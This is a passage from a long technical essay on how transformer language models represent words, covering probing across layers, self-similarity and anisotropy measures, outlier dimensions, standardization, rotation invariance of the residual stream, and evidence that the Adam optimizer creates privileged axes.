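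The balance between attention and feed-forward steps varies from model to model. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) examined PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, two models that handle both images and text. In PaliGemma, attention supplied 40 to 60% of the changes to text tokens through most layers. In Qwen2-VL, it supplied nearly 60 to 70% until the late layers, where the feed-forward share jumped. These are shares of each layer's update, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for BERT. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half, except the last few, change the stream much less relative to its size than earlier layers do.

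Several studies have tested whether the input word becomes harder to recover in these models too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained linear probes on 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B, to predict a word's base form, such as *walk* for *walked*. In English, accuracy started between 80 and 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models and least in the large next-token models. Probes for grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, stayed near 90 to 100% at every layer, so context obscures a word's base form much more than its grammatical form.

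In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, in which a probe had to pick the input token from the whole vocabulary. In Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for text similarity, accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around the middle, partly recovered later and fell again near the end. Zhang and colleagues also report a dip in the middle layers of Qwen3, but they probed what each layer adds to the stream, not the stream itself. Their result therefore means that the middle layers add little information about the token, though the stream may still contain that information.

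*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors in next-token transformers, so these models hardly ever lose the input completely. It also gives a way to recover the text one position at a time, from the first onward, by trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that reproduces the observed vector. A falling probe score therefore means that the word has become harder to read off with a weighted sum.

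The differences can still become very small. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs such as *ibuprofen* and *acetaminophen* in otherwise identical sentences. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the vectors of the two words stayed close together until the last few layers. The paper measured plain distance, which tends to grow as vectors get longer, so the words may look more similar in the early layers than they are. Its remedy, adding more static embeddings that supply a vector for the input token at every layer, improved the model's predictions, including for rare tokens.

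A model can also build a word's identity from context alone. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed words to models one character at a time, so the models never used the input table's row for the whole word. It then compared the models' internal vectors with the rows of that table. At the best layers, this comparison recovered 51.1% to 96.8% of the whole-word tokens, depending on the model and dataset.

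## How much of a contextual vector is fixed by the word?

BERT gives *bank* a different vector in every sentence, but those vectors may still have a lot in common. If they were nearly identical, claim 1 would be almost true of BERT, and a table could replace the model. If they were no more alike than the vectors of two random words, we could learn nothing about the word from a value on an axis. Researchers find where a model lies between these extremes by collecting many occurrences of a word and measuring how much their vectors differ.

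### Comparing a word with itself

The best-known measurements come from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh ran three models on sentences from the SemEval similarity tests of 2012 to 2016 and measured only words that appeared in at least five different contexts. The models were BERT-base; GPT-2, a twelve-layer transformer that predicts the next token; and ELMo, an older model with two layers of recurrent networks, which process a text word by word.

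A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors in one layer. For a word with n occurrences and vectors x₁ to x_n,

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ cos(x_i, x_j),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different occurrences. A static embedding always scores 1.

A self-similarity score of 0.95 is high if two random words have a cosine near 0, but low if they have a cosine of 0.99. Ethayarajh measured anisotropy, the tendency of all vectors to point the same way, as the average cosine between randomly chosen words in the same layer, using a sample of 1,000 vectors. Subtracting this baseline gives the adjusted self-similarity.

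In GPT-2, the baseline cosine between two random words averages about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also become more anisotropic with depth, except in BERT's last layer. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a static vector from a word's letters, has a baseline near zero.

Adjusted self-similarity falls with depth in all three models and almost disappears in GPT-2's last layer. Function words have some of the lowest scores, and the five lowest in ELMo are *and*, *of*, *'s*, *the* and *to*. Ethayarajh infers that the variety of contexts a word appears in, more than its number of meanings, makes its vectors vary. This inference depends on these words having few meanings. That is debatable for a word like *to*, which marks a verb in *to swim* and a destination in *to Paris*.

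Ethayarajh also compared each word's vector with the average vector of its sentence. In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence become more alike in higher layers. In BERT, they become less alike but remain more alike than those of random words. In most layers of GPT-2, they are hardly more alike than those of random words.

### Does a static vector explain less than 5% of the variance?

Ethayarajh's most quoted result uses another measure, maximum explainable variance (MEV). It is meant to show how well the best possible static vector could replace a word's contextual vectors. Stack the word's n vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … The square of the largest, σ₁², is the highest sum of squared values that the n vectors can have along any one direction. The squares of all the singular values add up to the total squared length of the vectors. The measure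 is the ratio of the two:

MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σ σ_i².

Ethayarajh subtracts the MEV of random words from the measured MEV and reports that the result averages less than 5% in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Without the subtraction, the average is still below 5% in every layer of ELMo and BERT, but it is about 30% in most layers of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concludes that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case.

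The figures for ELMo and BERT cannot come from the printed formula. Let x̄ be the average of the word's vectors, and consider the direction of x̄. The vectors' values along it average |x̄|, so their squares add up to at least n|x̄|². The best direction must do at least as well, so σ₁² is also at least n|x̄|². If Q is the average squared length of the vectors, the total squared length is nQ, and therefore

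MEV(w) ≥ |x̄|² / Q.

For vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of c, the right-hand side equals (1 + (n − 1)c) / n. Ten occurrences with an average cosine of 0.6 therefore score at least 0.64. Identical vectors score exactly 1, as in ELMo's input layer (layer 0 in the paper). A word with five occurrences scores at least 0.2, even if its vectors are all at right angles.

This formula gives values far above 5% for real BERT vectors. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, list |x̄|² and Q for 34 words at layer 6 of BERT-base. These values give a lower bound on MEV of 0.49 for *once*, 0.62 for *hunter* and 0.83 for *winked*, and at least 0.49 for all 34 words. They used text from novels and the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, while Ethayarajh used the version that keeps them. These differences are very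 unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

The likely explanation is that the calculation subtracted the word's average vector, a step known as centring, which the paper doesn't mention. Centring makes a large difference for vectors like these four invented ones: (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Before centring, they are almost the same, and the static vector (10, 0, 0) would replace them well.

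| Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The printed formula, without centring | 99% |
| Subtract the average, then find the best direction | 50% |
| Find the best direction without centring, then measure the spread around the average along it | 0% |

Ordinary centring (second row) may not produce figures as low as those reported. After centring, n vectors span at most n − 1 directions, so the best direction explains at least 1/(n − 1) of the variance. For a word with five occurrences, that minimum is 25%, and an average below 5% would require most words to occur more than 20 times. The calculation in the third row has no such minimum.

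The third row would also fit another result in the paper. Ethayarajh used each word's first principal component as a static vector, and these vectors did well on tests of word meaning. Without centring, the first component is nearly the same as the average. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, found a cosine of 0.999 between the two for BERT's last layer, whether the tokens came from one sentence or were drawn at random from many. The match should be at least as close for occurrences of one word, since they resemble each other more than random tokens do. With centring, the first component would be the direction in which a word's uses differ most, which would be unlikely to work as a vector for the word.

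A centred figure instead measures how much of the difference between a word's uses lies along a single line. If a word's vectors were identical except for a tiny amount of independent noise on each of 768 axes, a static vector could replace them almost perfectly, yet with enough occurrences the best line would explain little more than 1/768 of the differences. If a word's uses formed two tight, distant clusters, the figure would be close to 100%, although no single vector could represent both. A low centred figure is therefore evidence against two tight clusters per word, and to that extent it supports Ethayarajh's view that the models don't simply pick from a short list of sense vectors. It doesn't indicate that the word itself contributes little to its vectors.

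The ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, lists no correction to Ethayarajh's paper. Ethayarajh repeats the 5% figure in a summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog and adds that vectors without any contextual variation would score 100%. The 100% score is correct for the printed formula, but if the vectors are centred first, identical vectors have no variance to explain.

### A better way to divide the vector

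The quantities that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured answer the original question more directly. For each word,

Q = M + V,

where Q is again the average squared length, M is the squared length of the average vector, and V is the variance around that average, added up over all the axes. In BERT's layer 6, *once* has Q = 494, of which 240 is M and 254 is V. For *winked*, Q is 486, M is 405 and V is only 81. Q hardly differs between words, because BERT's normalization keeps the lengths similar, so a word with a shorter average vector must have a larger spread. Frequent words tend to have the larger spread, in line with Ethayarajh's result for function words.

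V also roughly measures how badly claim 1 fails. If the variance were divided equally among the 768 axes, the value on each axis would have a standard deviation of 0.58 for *once* and 0.32 for *winked*. The typical size of a value, computed in the same way from Q, is 0.80 for both words.

M overstates what the word contributes, however, because it includes whatever all words have in common. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira therefore also divided up the vectors of all words together:

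Q = M_all + V_between + V_within.

M_all is the squared length of the average vector over all occurrences of all words. V_between measures how far each word's average lies from that overall average, and V_within measures how far occurrences lie from their word's average. The word fixes a share V_between / (V_between + V_within) of the variation that remains after the overall average is subtracted.

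Yamagiwa and Shimodaira calculated these terms from about 12 million token occurrences for two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (BERT's architecture with a revised training procedure). In all six models, M_all's share of Q and V_within's share of the variance grow with depth, so the share that the word fixes shrinks. For the five most frequent of the 34 example words, which include *his* and *had*, context accounts for 35 to 48% of the squared length at BERT's middle layer. The rest is the word's own part plus the shared part.

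### One axis can dominate the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few axes produce most of the anisotropy in transformers. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per axis, u_k v_k / (|u| |v|). To find how much each axis contributes, they averaged its term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the axis with the largest contribution, recomputed every cosine, and calculated r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

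| Vectors | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest axis | r² without that axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 10% | 0.987 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.046 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.213 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | 0.124 |

In layer 11 of BERT, one axis dominates cosine similarity, and the other 767 together explain less than 5% of its variation. Ranking pairs of tokens by cosine in that layer therefore mostly ranks them by their values on that one axis. In GPT-2's last layer, the effect is spread over several axes, and three must be removed before the share of variation explained by the rest (r²) drops to 0.232. No axis has a comparable effect in word2vec or GloVe, although GloVe has a few abnormal axes.

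Researchers call such axes outlier dimensions, and Timkey and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, a transformer the same size as BERT-base, the value on axis 667 averages 180. The values on the other axes average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

An outlier dimension can dominate the cosine even if its value changes little from token to token. If two tokens both have the value 10 on that axis, it adds 100 to their dot product and nothing to their squared distance. If one of them has 11 instead, it adds 110 to the dot product but only 1 to the squared distance. Distances are therefore less sensitive to a large average value. In BERT's last layer, distances computed without the largest outlier explain 99% of the variation in the original distances, compared with 21% for cosines. In layer 11 the figure for distances is only 43%, because the method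 removes the axis with the highest variance, and that axis varies enough in this layer to affect distances too.

Ethayarajh's subtraction of the baseline doesn't remove the effect of an outlier axis. Suppose each vector consists of an outlier axis with the constant value m and a remainder of length 1. If the remainders have an average cosine of 0.8 between uses of the same word and 0 between random words, the cosines of the full vectors are (m² + 0.8) / (m² + 1) and m² / (m² + 1). The adjusted self-similarity is their difference, 0.8 / (m² + 1). It falls from 0.4 at m = 1 to 0.08 at m = 3, although the remainders haven't changed. An outlier that grows with depth can therefore make a word's vectors seem to depend more on context in deeper layers, even if the remainders don't.

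Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis after removing the five axes that contributed most to the cosine in each layer. The average cosine between random words was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. In some layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, occurrences of the same word had seemed no more alike than random words, but after the removal they were clearly more alike in every layer. Differences between models in the similarity of words within a sentence also mostly disappeared, and this similarity now rose steadily with depth.

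The near-total loss of word identity in GPT-2's last layer was therefore an artefact, but a milder loss with depth is probably real. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's variance-based shares also show it, and a constant offset on one axis doesn't affect variance. An axis with very high variance does affect the shares, so they may still be somewhat distorted. The probing results in the previous section, where a word's base form was harder to recover from deeper layers, are further evidence of this loss.

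### What the outlier dimensions carry

The most extreme values on these axes often belong to particular positions or tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values on the highest-variance axis in each layer and found separate peaks for the first token of the input and for the full stop. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the vectors of two tokens that each come first in their texts have an average cosine above 0.99, whatever the words are. For tokens in other positions, the average is 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. The same axis often behaves this way through many layers because the residual stream carries its value forward.

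The origin of the outliers is less clear. Timkey and van Schijndel point to three lines of work from 2021. Ziyang Luo and colleagues examined the role of the position vectors that the model adds at the input. Olga Kovaleva and colleagues attributed much of the damage that outliers do to the scaling factors in layer normalization, the gains g_k. An unusually large gain would make its axis stand out for every token. Daniel Biś and colleagues focused on how often tokens occur in the training text. These accounts may describe parts of one process, but Timkey and van Schijndel leave unifying them to future work. Training can't be the whole explanation for anisotropy in general, since Wang and colleagues found that the average and the first principal component also nearly coincide in the last few layers of untrained transformers.

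An axis can be large without being important to the model, because the model's next matrix can give it a small weight, whereas the cosine counts all axes equally. Timkey and van Schijndel tested importance by setting one axis at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the axes that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between an axis's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was weaker in BERT's last layer. Outlier dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary axes did, but much less than their share of the cosine would suggest. Discarding them therefore stops them from dominating the similarity measure, but may also remove something the model uses.

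Newer models are also anisotropic, but to very different degrees. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average similarity of words in Llama models is fairly stable through the middle layers and rises toward the end. Letting a small Llama model attend to later words as well as earlier ones, as BERT does, made its vectors more alike in every layer, although the researchers had expected the opposite. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six large language models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. A high average may or may not be due to a few axes, so each model needs to be checked axis by axis.

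### Standardizing the axes

The simplest remedy is standardization. For each axis k, compute the mean μ_k and the standard deviation s_k over many tokens, and replace each value x_k with

z_k = (x_k − μ_k) / s_k.

Every axis then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so none can dominate through size alone. z_k is also more informative than x_k for reading a single axis. For example, a raw value of 180 on XLNet's axis 667 looks enormous but is average for that axis.

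Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardization on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosines of the averages with the ratings. Standardization improved the match in almost every layer of all four transformers, except for the early layers of BERT. The last layers had matched the ratings much less well than the middle ones, but after standardization they did about as well or better. Earlier researchers had taken the lower scores in the last layers as a sign that these layers specialize in the training task and lose word meaning. These results suggest that the last layers retain word meaning and that the outliers kept the cosine from measuring it well.

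Subtracting the mean alone also helped, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers have a high variance as well as a high mean. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks helped in most cases, as did subtracting the mean and then removing the few directions of greatest variance, though both usually helped less than standardization.

Standardization depends on the choice of axes. It works because each outlier lies along one native axis, or very close to one. After a random rotation, each outlier would be spread over all 768 axes, and dividing each axis by its standard deviation would no longer isolate it. This does not establish whether the ordinary native axes are special too.

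### What survives an average over contexts

If a word contributes something stable to each of its contextual vectors, averaging those vectors over many sentences should reveal it, because the effects of different contexts partly cancel. The average is a static embedding, which researchers can test against GloVe and word2vec.

The principal-component vectors that Ethayarajh took from BERT's first layer outperformed both GloVe and fastText on six of nine tests. On SimLex-999, a test of strict similarity, their correlation with human ratings was 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for fastText. They scored below both on two tests and below fastText alone on another. Vectors from BERT's higher layers did worse, and those from GPT-2 were far behind on most tests. Outlier dimensions may explain part of GPT-2's poor results, since the vectors were not standardized.

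The baselines in that comparison were weak. In *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, Gupta and Jaggi (2021) tested a GloVe table that scored 0.376 on SimLex-999, higher than any of Ethayarajh's vectors. They also trained a skip-gram model on the same Wikipedia text they used for BERT, with the same number of axes. The scores below are average correlations with human ratings on five sets of word pairs.

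| Static vectors | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GloVe, 300 axes | 0.465 |
| fastText, 300 axes | 0.528 |
| Skip-gram, 768 axes | 0.541 |
| Average of BERT's vectors, best layer | 0.543 |
| Trained with BERT's help | 0.603 |

The averaging method in the fourth row comes from Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2020). It beats GloVe but only ties with a well-tuned skip-gram model, so an average over BERT's contexts contains about as much word meaning as good static embeddings. The scores level off as the corpus grows. Bommasani and colleagues also tried giving the model each word without a sentence, and the resulting vectors did very badly. For RoBERTa, the best layer to average was the input layer, before attention has added anything, with a score of 0.560.

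For the last row, Gupta and Jaggi trained a new static table instead of averaging a word's own vectors. They used word2vec's loss, but replaced the neighbour's vector c with the average of BERT's vectors for the whole sentence. Training thus gave each word a static vector that has a high dot product with the average vectors of sentences containing the word and a low one with those of other sentences. The gain over skip-gram suggests that BERT's vectors for the context provide a better training signal than a sum of static neighbour vectors.

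Static tables made in this way remain useful because looking up a vector takes almost no computation compared with running a transformer. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) extracted word vectors from a transformer trained to compare sentences, then used principal component analysis to remove parts that don't matter for sentence meaning. After further training, a plain average of these word vectors represented a sentence much better than earlier static models did. On some datasets it came close to SimCSE, a basic transformer for the same task.

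All these results concern distances between words, so they are evidence that the vector as a whole has a stable lexical part, not that any single axis is stable or readable. They also don't distinguish between a word's senses. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira cite work by Andrey Kutuzov and colleagues (2022) in which ELMo's vectors for ambiguous words such as *cell* cluster by meaning. The clusters may not be tight, since the sense classifiers in the previous section did only somewhat better with BERT's full vector than they would have by always guessing the most frequent sense. V_within therefore includes variation both between senses and among uses of the same sense.

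An average over all uses lies between the clusters, closer to the sense used more often. In column D of the table in the first section, *bank* is 4.6 on the money axis in the company report and 0.4 in the hiking guide. If nine out of ten uses are financial, the average is 4.18, close to the static value of 4 in column A. This is about right for the financial uses but far too high for riverbanks. With an even split, the average would be 2.5, which fits neither sense.

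## Are the axes inside a transformer arbitrary?

Outlier dimensions lie on single native axes, or very close to them, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. Yet most of the arithmetic in a transformer gives no axis a special role. A model has a "privileged basis" if its native axes differ systematically from randomly rotated ones. Either the architecture or the training could cause this.

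### Rotating a whole model

Most recent models use RMS normalization, which is simpler than BERT's layer normalization. It divides a vector h by the root mean square of its values, without subtracting the mean, and then multiplies each axis by a learned gain. Leave the gains aside for a moment and write N(h) for the division. A rotation Q doesn't change the length of h, so it doesn't change the root mean square either, and

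N(Qh) = Q N(h).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can therefore rotate an entire transformer without changing its output. The proof rotates every row of the embedding table by Q, so the residual stream starts as Qh instead of h. It replaces every matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ, where Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so the matrix computes WQᵀ N(Qh) = WQᵀQ N(h) = W N(h), as before. It replaces every matrix W that writes to the stream with QW, so its output is in the new coordinates. All queries, keys, values and predictions stay the same, although the numbers on the stream's axes change.

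The gains complicate this. Suppose the stream has two axes and holds (3, 4), and one row of a matrix reads it with weights (2, 1). The rotation is the one from the first section, with new axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The results omit the division by the root mean square, which is the same in every case.

| Case | Stream | Gains | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gains | (3, 4) | none | (2, 1) | 10 |
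| No gains, rotated | (5, 0) | none | (2, −1) | 10 |
| With gains | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 18 |
| With gains, rotated | (5, 0) | (1, 3) | (2, −1) | 10 |
| Gains merged into the weights, then rotated | (5, 0) | none | (3.6, 0.2) | 18 |

If the gains stay in place, the rotation changes the result from 18 to 10. Merging the gains into the weights first changes the weights from (2, 1) to (2, 3) without changing the model's output, and the rotation then doesn't change the output either. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that unmerged gains are compatible with every rotation only if they are all equal.

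With 768 axes, this leaves 294,528 degrees of freedom. They don't include the stretching that word2vec's loss allows, because stretching would change the vectors' lengths and so the normalization. The freedom also doesn't extend to the inside of the feed-forward step, where the model applies a function to each of the expanded numbers separately. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, classify the changes that each component allows. With the function that BERT and GPT-2 use there, the only allowed change is renumbering the axes. These inner axes, usually called neurons, are therefore privileged by construction.

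Engineers already use the freedom to rotate the residual stream. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate it to align with its directions of greatest variance, then delete the directions with the least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while preserving 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove outliers before storing a model's numbers in 4 bits.

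### BERT's gains act on the stream itself

Layer normalization also subtracts the mean of all the axes from each one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which every axis has the same value. This is easy to fix in GPT-2 and similar models. Because they normalize a copy of the stream before each step, one can subtract the mean inside the matrices that write to the stream and merge the gains into the matrices that read from it. The converted model uses RMS normalization, and its stream can be rotated freely.

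Even without the conversion, the effect of rotation may be small. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, rotated a randomly initialized transformer with layer normalization and about a million parameters, and its predictions barely changed. But gains normally start at 1 and differ from axis to axis only after training, so this test probably measured just the effect of subtracting the mean.

BERT normalizes the stream itself. Let n be the normalized vector before the gains g and biases b. The next step and the next addition both use gn + b. The next step's matrices can absorb the gains, but the addition has no matrix to absorb them. Rotating BERT would therefore require inserting a full 768 × 768 matrix into the path leading to each of its 24 additions, which would make it a different architecture. The biases don't prevent rotation, since a rotated list of biases is still one constant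 per axis.

If the gains are all different, the only rotations left generally renumber the axes or reverse all the signs at once. BERT's design therefore distinguishes its native axes from other directions, but it doesn't determine what information ends up on them.

### How Adam favours the native axes

In models whose architecture allows free rotation, something else must put the outliers on single axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 axes. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 axes had a value beyond ±6 for at least one token. A feature that pointed in a random direction would contribute only about 3% of its length (1/√1280) to each axis.

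Kurtosis measures the effect without requiring a threshold. The kurtosis of a vector's values x_k is the average of ((x_k − m)/s)⁴, where m is their mean and s their standard deviation. It is 3 for a bell curve and for a sum of features in random directions, but extreme values raise it steeply. If 767 values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one other value is 20, the kurtosis is about 91. The trained model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

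Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes. They trained a model without mean subtraction and with a single gain for all axes, and its outliers were at least as extreme. They also tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic favours the native axes. Rotating the trained model changed its loss of about 3.02 by less than a new random seed would.

They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every step that reads or writes it. It learned as well as a model without the rotation. The kurtosis in the stream was 3, but the vectors had outliers again once the model rotated them back for the next step. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the model stores its weights. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared, which suggests that the layers build them up together.

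This left the optimizer as the main suspect. Adam, the usual training rule for transformers, resembles the AdaGrad rule used for GloVe. It changes each weight w_k by

Δw_k = −η m_k / (√v_k + ε),

where m_k is a running average of the weight's gradient, v_k is a running average of the squared gradient, η sets the step size and ε is a tiny constant. Because each weight has its own v_k, the direction of a step depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, since they had not trained a model without it.

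In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on children's stories with Adam and with a form of plain gradient descent. With Adam, the kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value of 3. With gradient descent, it stayed at 3 throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a small model. It doesn't rule out a milder preference for the native axes under gradient descent, because features that follow a bell curve would also give a kurtosis of 3.

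*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains how the preference arises. It studies losses that, like word2vec's, depend on two tables only through their product. Rotating the starting tables doesn't change the product at any step of gradient descent. With Adam, the rotation generally changes the product from the first step on, because squaring the coordinates of a rotated gradient isn't the same as rotating the squared coordinates. Renumbering the axes or reversing the sign of one doesn't change the product under Adam, and these are exactly the changes that claim 3 allows.

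Singh also tested pairs of small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 47. The models in each pair initially computed the same function, but their query and key matrices were rotated differently. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, or a version of Adam in which all weights share one v, the rotated pairs stayed as close together as the control pairs. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in the residual stream because these rotations act inside attention heads.

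Adam may also benefit from the native coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) that Adam trained GPT-2 about 16% more slowly when they randomly rotated the coordinates of all the weights together. The layers probably don't need to share a set of axes for Adam to benefit, because Elhage and colleagues' model learned at the normal speed with a different rotation at every read and write.

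Newer optimizers may weaken the preference for particular axes. Singh shows that if the axes are rotated, the updates made by Muon, which some developers now use in place of Adam, rotate with them. Models trained with Muon should therefore have less distinctive axes. The effect may be partial because developers often keep Adam for the embedding table and the output matrix, as Gong and colleagues note.

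### Testing the axes of twelve models

Outliers concern only a few axes, but de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested native axes in general in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They used 12 models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Three were Mamba models, which don't use attention. For each of 627 sentences, they averaged each model's token vectors, leaving out the first token and any final punctuation because these often have extreme values.

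Their score compares a model with a target axis by axis. Let X be a table of the model's values, with one row per sentence and one column per axis, and let Y be a table of the target's values for the same sentences. For each column Y_j, the program finds the column X_i(j) with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, on a training set. It then measures the correlation of the same two columns on held-out sentences, reversing the sign if the training correlation was negative. The score is the average over all d_Y columns of Y:

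score = (1 / d_Y) Σ ± r(X_i(j), Y_j).

The researchers then replaced X with XQ for ten random rotations Q and recomputed the score. A lower score after rotation means the native axes match the target better than random ones do. Finally, they searched for the rotation with the highest score, again fitting on one part of the data and testing on another.

The comparison between models used Pythia-160M as the reference. The score averaged 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. The pair of Pythia-160M and a copy trained from another seed had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered that score by about as much as it lowered the others.

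For the brain comparison, the columns of Y were voxels, small volumes of the brain's language network, recorded while people read the same sentences in two experiments. The other targets were linguistic features. Some were yes-or-no properties, such as whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a phrase names the right category (caterpillars are insects, not gems). Others were people's ratings of 13,372 words for how strongly they involve each of six senses and how pleasant, exciting and controllable the things they refer to are.

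| Target | Native score minus random score | Cases with a positive gap | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs | above native in all 12 |
| Brain, first experiment | 0.007 | 12 of 12 models | 0.057 |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.010 | 12 of 12 models | 0.067 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models | 0.678 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models | 0.778 |
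| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models | 0.603 |

The brain scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Two recordings of the same voxel correlated at only 0.03 on average in one experiment and 0.06 in the other. The native scores were 0.044 and 0.047, about a third of the way from the random score to the best one. For the other models and the linguistic features, de Varda and colleagues describe the gap between the native score and the best rotation's score as large. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best.

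A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks at once scored within 0.015 of the rotations fitted separately to each task. The separate rotations alone might seem an unfair standard, because the best rotation for a yes-or-no feature only has to turn one axis toward the direction that predicts the feature, so its score is close to what a linear probe could reach.

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear readouts to predict each feature and measured the kurtosis of the readout's weights across the axes. In every model, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than after random rotations, so a few native axes carried an unusually large share of the weight. The researchers suggest that such sparse readouts reduce interference between features, though they didn't test this.

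The gap develops mainly during training. The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Before training, the gap averaged 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. After 143,000 steps it averaged 0.014, with the largest increase after about step 30,000. This fits the idea that Adam is responsible, but the study didn't vary the optimizer. De Varda and colleagues propose a possible explanation for the gap. If a stream axis gets most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons, it will respond to much the same things as those neurons, which can recur across models because their axes are privileged by construction.

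A privileged axis need not have a meaning a person can name. The score uses the best of hundreds of axes for each target, and the same axis may be the best match for several unrelated features. An axis that responds a little to plurals, food and legal language could score higher than a random direction on all three and still fail claim 2. The comparisons with other models and with the brain also used averages over whole sentences, so they don't show how an axis behaves for single occurrences of a word.

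### Two training runs, one rotation apart

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) concludes that retrained models differ by what looks like a completely random rotation, which seems to contradict these results. McCann compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. For each pair, McCann used a standard formula to find the rotation R that brought one model's vectors as close as possible to the other's on a single batch of text.

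To test the match, McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the others' vectors poorly, and from the third layer on it did worse than always guessing the average vector. After McCann applied the rotation R, its reconstructions explained 85 to 99% of the variance. Even then, the activity of individual dictionary entries in the two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, so the match was incomplete.

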